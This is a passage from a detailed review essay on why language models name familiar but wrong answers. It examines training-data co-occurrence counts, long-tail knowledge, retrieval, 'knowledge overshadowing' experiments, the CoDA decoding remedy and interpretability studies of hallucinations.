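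This result counts against treating the *Seinfeld* error as a smaller version of what happened to Hood. shubhamg suggests that documents about real events keep repeating the actual fact, whereas retellings of a sitcom scene can drift from the script. That is plausible, but eight questions about well-documented matters are weak evidence about how models treat a living person whom few articles mention. Where the models' recall was weak, they invented names out of real fragments, such as "the Lexington Committee". The study also can't show whether ChatGPT in 2023 would have passed the same test.

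The models sometimes doubted true statements about real events. When asked directly about the sinking of the *Empress of Ireland*, one model stated the documented finding, but when the user asserted the same finding, it disputed the statement or asked for sources in all five calls. shubhamg writes in the summary that every false doubt involved real people, but the detailed results also include fiction. For example, in two or three of five calls, Fable 5 denied that a real episode of *Frasier* existed.

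### Whether retelling put George in the chair

shubhamg's explanation is that a model prefers the "more fluent" version of a story, meaning one that training text repeated more often or one that fits the character better. Only the first of these would make the error frequency-driven. The script itself associates George with beating a polygraph. Elaine compares Jerry to him when Jerry thinks of trying it, and George has the line that people quote. A model could learn from the whole series that lying is George's business and assign him the test, even if no page ever said that he took it.

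Frequency is a more plausible explanation for errors about a scene from *Arrested Development*. The character George Michael sets fire to the family's banana stand with Michael's blessing, but Michael has the famous line about burning it down. Even when the prompt described exactly what happened, 11 of 16 model responses stated that Michael had acted alone, and tidier phrasing made no difference. That shorter version may well be the one most people repeat.

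A single popular retelling explains the polygraph errors less well. Sonnet 5 never put George in Jerry's place. Sonnet 4.6 named George in 11 of 12 direct answers when it reasoned at length and Elaine in 11 of 12 when it didn't reason. If web pages had made George the standard wrong answer, models from the same company would more likely have agreed on him. Measuring a model's hidden states might show whether one answer was suppressing another, but the study examined only outputs.

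Most of the effect also comes from the polygraph question. Fifteen further questions about fiction produced one clear role error, and that came after the user had suggested the wrong answer. Most conditions had between 5 and 36 calls, and all the systematic data came from one company's models. shubhamg never ran the planned comparison with facts that have no tempting wrong answer, and labels everything after the preregistered pilot exploratory.

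Nor did shubhamg count how many pages about "The Beard" say George took the test and how many say Jerry did. The claim that the version with George is more popular is inferred from the script and the models' mistakes, so it has much the same weakness as Nieman Lab's explanation of the Bernklau case.

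## Counting names in the training text: wrong answers and missing answers

A researcher has to search a model's training text to find out whether a wrong answer appears there more often than the right one. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't run that search for Brian Hood or the polygraph in *Seinfeld*. The research group EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo and GPT-J models on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. In 2023 Kang and Choi used the Pile to compare those models' mistakes with the number of documents in which the names appear together.

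### Ranking answers by count alone

Kang and Choi tested the models on 8,856 facts from LAMA, a standard test set. The facts cover 41 relations, each with its own template, such as "[X] is owned by [Y]". The models ranked the possible answers for each fact, and hits@1 is the share of facts for which they ranked the right answer first.

For each subject and each possible answer, Kang and Choi counted the documents in the Pile that contain both, however far apart. This gives a conditional probability:

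P(object | subject) = documents with both ÷ documents with the subject

Common words score well on this measure with almost any subject. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for that by dividing by P(object), the share of all documents that contain the object:

PMI = log [P(object | subject) ÷ P(object)]

Suppose "Paris" appears in 5% of all documents and in 50% of those that mention France. Its PMI with France is then log 10, because it is ten times as common in documents that mention France as in documents overall.

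Kang and Choi then answered the questions without a model, by choosing the word that appeared in the most documents with the subject. They tried several restrictions on the candidate words. Under the tightest, the candidates for a question about an owner were only the words that correctly answered some question about owners. Co-occurrence alone recovered about 60% of the facts, as many as GPT-J, the largest of the four models, with 6 billion parameters (weights).

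Agreement with the counts does not mean that GPT-J was only counting. People write about true facts, so the right name usually appears often with the subject, and a model that had properly learned who owns what would also agree with the counts. Failures are more informative, because in those cases the name that appears most often with the subject can differ from the correct one.

### What GPT-J said instead

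Kang and Choi list five of GPT-J's errors, with the number of documents that each answer shares with the subject:

| Question | Right answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
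| Where is Were Ilu? | Ethiopia (129) | Israel (254) |

The imagined Toronto example is not among them, although its counts, 246 for Toronto and 19 for Ottawa, match those for London and Detroit in the first row. Zhang and colleagues still cite it to illustrate what Kang and Choi showed about models.

Bell Labs is the best of the real cases, because 1,744 documents gave the model plenty of opportunity to learn about Nokia, but it isn't clear which kind of frequency misled it. Google's count is about three times Nokia's, but Nokia would still have the higher PMI if Google appears in more than three times as many documents overall, which seems likely. GPT-J may therefore have chosen Google because it is common in the training text overall, not because it is especially associated with Bell Labs. The weakness of the Tim Mitchell case is that Kang and Choi matched names as strings of words, so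 many of the 246 documents may be about a different Tim Mitchell.

Over all of GPT-J's failures, its answer had a higher count than the right one in 38%. In the other 62% it chose a word that was no more frequent than the right answer, so a more frequent rival cannot explain most of its mistakes. The proportion varied enormously with how common the right answer was:

| Right answer's average share of the subject's documents | Average share for GPT-J's answer | Failures where GPT-J's answer had the higher count |
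|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |

Part of the rise from 0% to 95% is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the top row every document about the subject contains the right answer, so no other word can have a higher count, while in the bottom row almost any word can. If a model guessed at random among 100 candidates and the right answer ranked r-th by count, (r − 1)/99 of its wrong guesses would be more frequent than the right answer. That is 0% when the right answer ranks first, about half when it ranks 50th and 95% when it ranks 95th, even though the model's guesses don't depend on frequency.

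GPT-J was not guessing at random, though. On average, its wrong answers appeared in at least a quarter of the subject's documents, even where the right answer appeared in 1%, and a random candidate would rarely appear in so many. But London and France appear in documents about all sorts of subjects, so a model that had learned only that birthplaces are often London might produce similar figures. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the most common answer of the same type appears in more of the subject's documents than the right answer does, which Kang and Choi don't report.

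The lower rows also mix errors where GPT-J had seen the fact but chose a more common name with errors where it may never have seen the fact. If the right answer appears in only 1% of the documents that mention the subject, perhaps none of those documents states the fact.

Kang and Choi also tried to remove the effect. Further training on thousands of LAMA facts raised accuracy, but the models still did worse on facts whose names rarely appear together in the Pile, including facts from that further training. Leaving out up to half of the further-training facts, those with the highest P(object | subject), made GPT-J more accurate on the remaining rare facts and less accurate on frequent ones, but made almost no difference on facts outside the further training. Larger models, including GPT-4, were more accurate but showed the same correlation, using counts from the Pile in place of their unpublished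 training text. None of these comparisons changed the counts in the original training text, so they can't show whether changing them would change the errors.

### Learning the pair without the relation

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented countries suggests how a model could come to rely on co-occurrence. After training on plain statements, the models had learned which city goes with Andoria, one of the invented countries, but hardly distinguished "is" from "is not".

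Training on indirect text largely fixed this problem. For example, a passage might say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. It mentions all three cities equally often, so a model can't predict the colour from which city usually appears with France and has to use the fact that Paris is the capital. On multiple-choice questions about the invented countries, LLaMA 3 8B scored 58.2% after training on the plain text and 98.8% after training on the indirect text. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 42.5% and 100%, so greater size did not help with the plain text.

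Zhang's team also restored the weights the model had before this training, one layer at a time. (A model processes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights.) After training on plain text, answering direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, and answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. The team therefore reset the upper two-thirds to their original weights and trained the model on the same text again. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple choice and from 38.8% to 51.2% on questions that combine two facts. The middle layers had apparently learned the easy pattern so quickly that the lower layers had little left to learn.

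The results also held for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine several of these facts, LLaMA 3 8B scored 61.3% after training on the original statements, 66.2% with the reset and 74.6% after training on indirect text. These experiments all trained finished models further, and learning from scratch may work differently. In the plain text, no country had a wrong capital that appeared more often than the right one, so the experiments do not show what a model does in that case.

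### Facts that few documents mention

A model can also fail when no wrong answer competes with the right one, because its training text contains too little about the subject. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting relevant documents, which are those that mention both the main subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention Dante and Florence. They used software that identifies which person or place each name refers to, which avoids some of the confusion between people with the same name. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

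Kandpal's team read a sample of 300 documents counted as "relevant" and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. The remaining 40% mentioned both names but didn't help answer the question. *LMEnt* has since made such counts easier by labelling 400 million mentions of people, places and things in a training corpus, so researchers can sort a model's answers by how many passages contain both the subject and the answer.

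Even by this crude count, accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in the training text and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions were not simply harder.

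Kandpal's team then retrained a model on altered text, which is usually too expensive to do. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then drew 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both did badly on questions that had few. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for part of the drop.

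This is causal evidence only about the right answer. The model stops giving that answer when the documents that pair it with the subject are removed. Kandpal's team scored the replies as right or wrong and didn't analyse which wrong names replaced the right ones, or whether those names were frequent. Showing that a competing name caused the error would require keeping the documents about the right answer unchanged and adding or removing documents about the competing name.

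### When looking it up helped and when it hurt

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, using a measure that is easier to collect. Their dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, and they used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how much the web discusses it. Larger models were mostly better at remembering facts about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%.

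For some relations, accuracy hardly depended on the subject's popularity. Models did well on questions about the country of an obscure subject, apparently by using clues in its name, and for colours they often gave the most common answer, red. These are guesses based on spelling or the type of answer expected, and wrong ones are easy to mistake for errors caused by a frequent association with the subject.

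Mallen's team then gave each model one paragraph from Wikipedia, chosen by a search program. With the best-performing program, GPT-3's results on PopQA divided as follows:

| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected more answers than it spoiled, and it helped most with unpopular subjects. With popular subjects, the model's memory alone was often as good or better. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval corrected but in only 14% of those it spoiled. So retrieval mostly spoiled answers when the search failed to find a paragraph containing the right one.

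Their solution, adaptive retrieval, used the search only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, which they set separately for each relation using held-out questions. The best version, which also let GPT-3 write its own background paragraph for popular subjects, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points better than any system that treated all questions alike. The rule is based on what the model is likely to know and ignores competing answers. A famous athlete who lost a famous final would count as a popular subject, so the system might skip the search where a strong wrong association was most likely.

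### Recall in 2026

Both papers describe models that are now obsolete, and later results contradict their pessimism about the benefits of size, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Kandpal's team extrapolated from BLOOM that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Calderon and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of Wikipedia facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of them.

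The models still had difficulty recalling rare facts, but step-by-step reasoning reduced that too. It cut the share of facts that these two models failed to recall from between a quarter and a third to 11–12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of rare stored facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. Kandpal and Mallen only asked models the questions, so they could not distinguish facts a model had not stored from facts it had stored but could not recall. Some of the knowledge they counted as missing may have been stored.

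Wikipedia is a favourable test, however, since developers tend to include all of it in training. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, went further into obscure territory by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automatic service compared the 8,913 resulting references with library records, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. For 16 open models from four families, the following formula fitted the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1:

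score = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, actually scored 0.90 and 0.43 on those two topics. Size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores and the number of works explained a further 18%, leaving about 40% unexplained.

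The comparison is a little unfair to the rare topics. A model asked for ten references on climate change can choose from 1.2 million works, while ten references on rural school dropout would be almost a third of the database's works on that topic. The database is also only a stand-in for the training text, and nobody tested the effect of varying the amount of text on a topic. Smith co-founded the checking service, but other members of the team tested it against human reviewers, and it never accepted an invented reference. A second finding, which avoids the problem of small topics, is that larger models gave correct references to less-cited papers. The median paper among correct references had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

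The invented references show what a model may produce when it has nothing to recall. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Eight of the nine references that a small Llama model gave for political science were the same book with different years. Smith is a common name, but it has no particular connection with rural schools or climate change, so these errors don't fit the definition of a frequency-driven error. Scarce text on a topic predicts that a model will fail, but predicting which name it will give also requires knowing which other names are associated with the subject in the training text, and how strongly.

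Whether a gap leads to a wrong name depends on how readily the model guesses. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law and health, without search, and told them to decline if unsure. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. GPT-5's rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all questions wrongly.

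A year later, Claude Fable 5.1 had the top accuracy, 68%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which left out questions that had become too easy. The model's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Models now know much more than in 2022, and some rarely guess. The benchmark doesn't classify wrong answers by cause, so it can't show how many came from a rival answer that appears more often in the training text.

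### Changing the rival and keeping the question

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, came closer to isolating the rival. They wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and replaced the three wrong ones while keeping the question and the right answer. GPT-4o supplied the wrong options, and Wikipedia page views determined which were popular. These are the accuracies on 874 questions, most of which require combining several facts:

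| Model | Random wrong options | More popular than the right answer | Less popular than the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |

The first two models scored 6 to 7 points lower when the wrong options were popular than when they were random. The right answer stayed the same, so its rarity can't explain the difference. The two smaller models were not affected. Abdallah's team suggest this may be because a very famous name with no connection to the question is easy to eliminate.

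The paper's most dramatic figures are weaker evidence than they appear. It reports that 99.8% of errors in one test went to an option more popular than the right answer, but every wrong option in that test was supposed to be more popular, so a model choosing at random would have done the same. It also reports that 29% of errors turned into correct answers when the wrong options were less popular, but guessing among four options would correct about 25%.

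Abdallah's team also tested whether popular names can displace what a model knows. Five open models first answered the questions with no options, and the team kept the 1,529 correct answers. When the same models then had to choose between the right answer and three more popular names, they were right only 52% of the time. The popular names may have displaced what the models knew, but the multiple-choice format may also explain part of the drop, and the team gives no matching figure for unpopular options. Gemma 2 9B chose correctly on only 33.5% of the questions it had just answered correctly without options, which is not far above chance and suggests that it had trouble with multiple choice in general.

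*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports that models also often fail to use figures they have learned when ranking two things by a number, such as population. It treats popularity and co-occurrence as separate possible influences because an effect of one can easily be mistaken for an effect of the other. For example, Mount Everest is more popular than most mountains and probably also appears more often beside the word "tallest".

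Abdallah's experiment varied only popularity, not how often a name appeared with the subject. If the question is who won a tournament, a celebrity who never entered is a popular wrong answer, while the losing finalist may be less famous but appear in every report of the tournament. Testing the finalist's effect requires controlling how often each name appears with the subject in training, which researchers can do by writing the training text themselves.

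## Training models on deliberately unbalanced facts

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Yuji Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote training text that varied how often a rival answer appeared but kept the right answer's frequency constant. The more often the rival answer appeared, the more often models gave it instead of the right one. The researchers call this effect knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent fact suppresses a less frequent one that shares part of its wording.

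### Five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul

One training set has six items. Each asks where an event happened and then describes the event in a sentence. The answer is "Dubai" for five of the events and "Istanbul" for the sixth, in which the company Majorette moves its headquarters from Paris to London. The answers are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't have learned them earlier. If the trained model answers "Dubai" to the Majorette question, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one.

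The other sets follow the same pattern. Each statement has a part shared by the whole set, a distinctive part and an answer. A set contains 2 to 100 popular statements, which have different distinctive parts but the same answer, and one rare statement with a different answer. For the main experiment, the team replaced the words with random tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) to remove any effect of meaning, and trained models on them from scratch. They built 100 sets for each ratio of popular to rare statements.

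In this design, the rival answer never appears beside the distinctive part of the rare statement. "Dubai" often follows the shared question but never follows "Majorette". The sporting equivalent is crediting a champion who won five finals with a sixth they didn't win, rather than crediting a beaten finalist whose name fills the reports of that sixth final. These experiments show frequency producing confusion between similar events, so they don't separate the two.

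The error rate, R, compares two probabilities:

R = p(popular answer | rare question) ÷ p(popular answer | popular question)

Suppose a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the questions about Dubai events and to 45% of those about Istanbul events. R is the second rate divided by the first, which is 50%. Dividing stops a model from scoring well merely because it never learned the popular answer. Unrelated wrong answers, such as "Oslo", don't count, so R measures how much the popular answer displaces the correct one rather than general ignorance.

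### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is the number of popular statements for each rare one. Relative length, L, is the length of the whole question divided by the length of its distinctive part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model may complete with "Kim Jong Un", the distinctive part is the single token "singer" and the rest has six tokens, so L is (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. Model size, S, is the number of parameters. When the team varied one quantity and held the other two constant, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of that quantity:

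R(P) = α · log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β · log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ · log(S / S_c)

The remaining letters are constants estimated from the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate. The experiments covered P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. The plotted error rates range from roughly 20% to 60%.

The group's earlier paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives exact figures for a similar experiment. The team finetuned Llama 2 7B, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on invented events and their dates. The best straight line through the four results is R = 10.7 · ln(P / 0.17):

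| Popular statements per rare one | Measured error rate | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.7% | 43.4% |
| 25 | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| 50 | 58.8% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 70.5% | 68.1% |

The line stays within three points of every result, but the measured rates curve upwards. Doubling the ratio from 50 to 100 added 11.7 points, while the line rises 7.4 points per doubling. The line would also pass 100% at a ratio of about 2,000 to 1, so the law can only describe a limited range. On random tokens, the same model reached 100% at 100 to 1.

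### Whether larger models do worse

The claim about size is surprising because larger models generally recall more facts, as Calderon's results for the Gemma 3 family showed. Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models are also better at finding general patterns, such as "Questions like this have the answer Dubai", which is right for most of the set. A larger model could therefore store more facts and still apply a popular answer too widely when two questions look alike.

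The evidence that larger models make more of these errors is weaker than the evidence about popularity. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, Zhang and colleagues tested five sizes of Pythia, a family of models that share one design. The average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest model (160 million parameters) and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion), with the other three between 78% and 79%. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the largest model had a much higher error rate than the smallest (63.4% against 46.6%), but at 100 to 1 its rate was slightly lower (92.7% against 95.8%).

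Comparisons between model families mix the effect of size with other differences. In the 2025 finetuning runs, for example, the team updated the weights of the Pythia models and Phi-2 after every 16 examples, but updated the larger GPT-J, Llama 2 and Mistral models after every example. The larger models therefore went through 16 times as many updates in the same 40 passes over the data.

The 2025 paper also offers a mathematical argument, known as a generalisation bound. This is an upper limit on a model's error on new examples of the kind it trained on. For the popular statements, it has the form:

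error on new examples ≲ training error + 2μ · complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of popular statements, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and μ is a factor that shrinks as L grows. Complexity measures how well models of this kind could fit random noise. More popular statements or a longer shared part lower the limit. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the model generalises the popular pattern more readily, including to the rare question, where that pattern gives the wrong answer.

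That last step is an interpretation, since the formula covers only popular statements. Lowering an upper limit on the error also doesn't guarantee that the error falls. The formula doesn't yield a logarithm either. With δ at 0.05, the final term drops by 0.25 when m doubles from 2 to 4 but by only 0.05 when m doubles from 50 to 100, whereas the law requires an equal change with each doubling.

The bound doesn't support the claim about size, because the paper treats everything except m and L as constant. If size did affect the bound, it would probably be through complexity, which is usually greater for larger models. Greater complexity would raise the bound, which by the paper's interpretation would mean less overshadowing in larger models, not more.

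Zhang and colleagues tested the idea of excessive generalisation more directly in a 2024 experiment. They increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually helps a model generalise, and the error rate went up.

### Predicting errors in finetuned models

The team next finetuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary English. The tasks involved times, places, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. The team predicted the error rates using the lines fitted to random tokens, and the predictions were off by 8.0% on average. This figure is relative, so if the actual rate were 50%, a typical prediction would be off by 4 percentage points.

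The result is less impressive than it sounds. Over the same range of P, the plotted error rate for Llama 7B climbs to about 60% on questions about time and about 90% on logical reasoning. One line can't fit both, so the team seems to have adjusted the line's height for each task, in which case the random tokens predicted mainly the slope. The samples were also small, with ten sets per ratio and one rare statement in each, or only ten rare facts per ratio for each task.

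The paper gives anecdotes for real questions, not error rates. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but said 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead". DeepSeek-V3 wrongly listed Kaplan, who is known for a paper on scaling laws, as an author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title.

The training text of the open model OLMo is public, so the team could count mentions in it. OLMo's list of outstanding female AI scientists included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The team counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. A true count of zero would mean the error came from missing knowledge rather than overshadowing. But OLMo also correctly named Fei-Fei Li, so the count evidently missed some of what the model learned.

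### Boosting the word that the model ignored

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses each token of its answer and needs no retraining. Their example is the question "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning area?", to which the model Qwen answered "Yoshua Bengio", a Canadian. CoDA works as follows:

1. It deletes one token of the question at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If the predictions hardly change when "African" is missing, the model was probably ignoring that word.
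2. It keeps only plausible answers, those with at least 1% of the probability of the most likely one.
3. It scores each of these as log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question without "African") and picks the highest.

An answer that is plausible only when "African" is present counts as further evidence in the first step and receives a fixed deduction in the third.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Bengio" has a probability of 0.40 with the word and 0.50 without it, while an African researcher's name has 0.10 and 0.02. Bengio scores log 0.8, or −0.22, and the African researcher scores log 5, or 1.61, so the method picks the African researcher even though that name was originally four times less likely. The method can only promote an answer that the model already gives a reasonable probability, so it helps only when the model has learned the right answer but a more frequent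 one overrides it.

These are the percentages of answers that Llama 2 7B got exactly right. In NQ-Swap, the model gets a passage in which another name replaces the true answer, and it should follow the passage. In the proverb test, the model should end a well-known saying with an unusual word.

| Test | Most likely token | Best other method | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented events and dates | 41.4 | 53.6 | 65.0 |
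| Random tokens | 20.8 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 19.2 | 26.8 |
| Proverbs | 28.8 | 34.7 | 41.9 |

CoDA beat every alternative, but on three of the four tests the model still got more than half the answers wrong. A weak point is the first step, predicting an error in advance, which was only 20% to 40% accurate on the tests in ordinary language. Asking the model whether it was confident did worse, scoring below 6%. Improvement also became harder as P and L rose, which is when the remedy matters most.

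CoDA slightly lowers accuracy on some ordinary questions. In the paper's February 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues report that it lowered Llama 2's score from 75.6 to 73.8 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 42.7 to 41.2 on the exam questions of MMLU. It raised three other scores by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Each trial deletion also requires another run of the model. *ActiShade* (2026), a later method for questions that take several steps to answer, adds random noise to parts of the question instead of deleting them, to keep the chain of reasoning intact.

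### An error that comes and goes during training

The error rates so far are from the end of training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the rate after every pass through the data. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens arranged in the same way, with four shared tokens and one distinctive token in each question. The error rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to 0%.

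They explain this through the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. At first the model gets everything wrong, and most of the loss comes from the popular statements because there are more of them. Learning the popular answer for the whole group reduces the loss quickly. Once the model has mastered those statements, the rare ones account for more of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct them. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar sequence with their invented biographies, where performance plateaued before the models learned individual facts. Unbalanced data shortened that plateau but led to overfitting.

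Timing matters for the dispute about model size. In Huang's experiments, larger models began making the error sooner and also recovered sooner, so they would look worse than small models early in training and better later. This doesn't fully reconcile the two papers, because Zhang's team reports training the models until they converged and still finding many errors.

The models also recovered faster when the ratio of popular to rare statements was higher. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so a higher ratio left far fewer exceptions to learn. At six tokens per statement, 2.6 million tokens hold about 72,000 rare facts at a ratio of 5 to 1 and only about 4,300 at 100 to 1. Larger datasets, which contained more rare facts, slowed recovery. The faster recovery at higher ratios therefore does not necessarily contradict the log-linear law, though it appears to.

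Huang's team also traced the error inside the models with a method called PhantomCircuit. It runs a rare question and a matching popular one through the model and estimates how much each connection between components favors the right answer over the popular one. It then discards the connections that matter least, and the rest form the "circuit". As the error rate fell, the circuit gained attention heads (components that control how much the model draws on each earlier token) that concentrated on the distinctive token, and it lost some of these heads when the rate rose.

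Removing connections could restore a suppressed answer. In one model finetuned on invented facts, it raised the right answer's probability from 7% to 51%. But the team chose how many connections to keep by maximising the right answer's lead, so some success was to be expected. They list a handful of such cases and leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

### From invented facts to the web

In some ways these experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Nothing about Majorette's move suggests Istanbul, so the model has to memorise an arbitrary exception, whereas it learns the meaning of a word such as "female" or "African" from many other sentences. Web pages also state the same fact in different ways, but each of Zhang's rare facts has a single wording. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which also uses invented facts, includes several paraphrases of each one to strengthen learning. In Huang's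 experiments, however, natural language didn't make the error easier to unlearn, and models recovered more slowly on invented facts in ordinary English than on random tokens.

Other differences could make the problem worse on the web. Zhang's finetuned models saw each rare fact 40 times, once per pass, and a fact that appears on one obscure page may be repeated far less. Huang's team suggests that the scale and variety of real training data prolong overshadowing for this reason, but their largest dataset had 26 million tokens, while Llama 2's had trillions. Real facts also come in a range of frequencies, not in pairs of one popular and one rare answer. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) comes closer to this by finetuning models on invented biographies in which the share of facts that appear only once ranges from 15.5% to 99.8%.

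Applying the law to a real error also requires a value for P, and *The Future of Facts* points out that a fact's prevalence is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data. When GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, the relevant popular statements might have been those that link Google with Bell Labs, those that name Google as the owner of any company, or all those that mention Google, and the law gives a different error rate for each.

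## What happens inside the model when the familiar answer wins

When a model names a familiar but wrong person, it may have drawn on what it learned about the subject or guessed, and the answer alone rarely shows which. Researchers who have the model's weights can investigate by altering its calculations and seeing how the answer changes. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues did this with 12,293 questions about people. They found that errors based on learned associations look almost the same inside the model as correct answers.

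### From the subject's name to the answer

Each layer of a model updates a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every token of the text. Earlier research on correct answers divides factual recall into three steps. For the prompt "The name of the father of Barack Obama is", they are:

1. The early layers build a representation of the subject. The hidden states at "Barack Obama" come to hold information about him.
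2. In the middle layers, attention passes this information to the last position, the word "is".
3. The upper layers read out the relevant item, his father's name, and make it the most probable next word.

None of these steps requires the answer to be true. Cheang and colleagues point out that Obama's name often appears with Chicago, so a model might say that he was born there instead of in Honolulu. (Their example of the same association producing a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there and studied elsewhere, so the example is itself an error of the kind they describe.)

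### Sorting errors by blocking attention

The questions asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang's team ran each prompt twice, and the second time they blocked attention to the subject's name, which cut off step 2. They then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

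With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two answers are possible. The divergence is about 0.40 if blocking lowers the chosen answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, and about 0.01 if it lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2.

A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for the model's correct answers. Otherwise it is an unassociated hallucination, a guess that hardly depends on who the subject is. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. The figure for Mistral 7B was 14%.

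The mix depended heavily on how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. These are the shares of all LLaMA's answers in the lowest and highest of three popularity groups:

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors therefore made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular. This fits the idea that a model needs to be trained on a good deal of text about someone before it can form a misleading association. But even for popular people, most wrong answers were closer to guesses.

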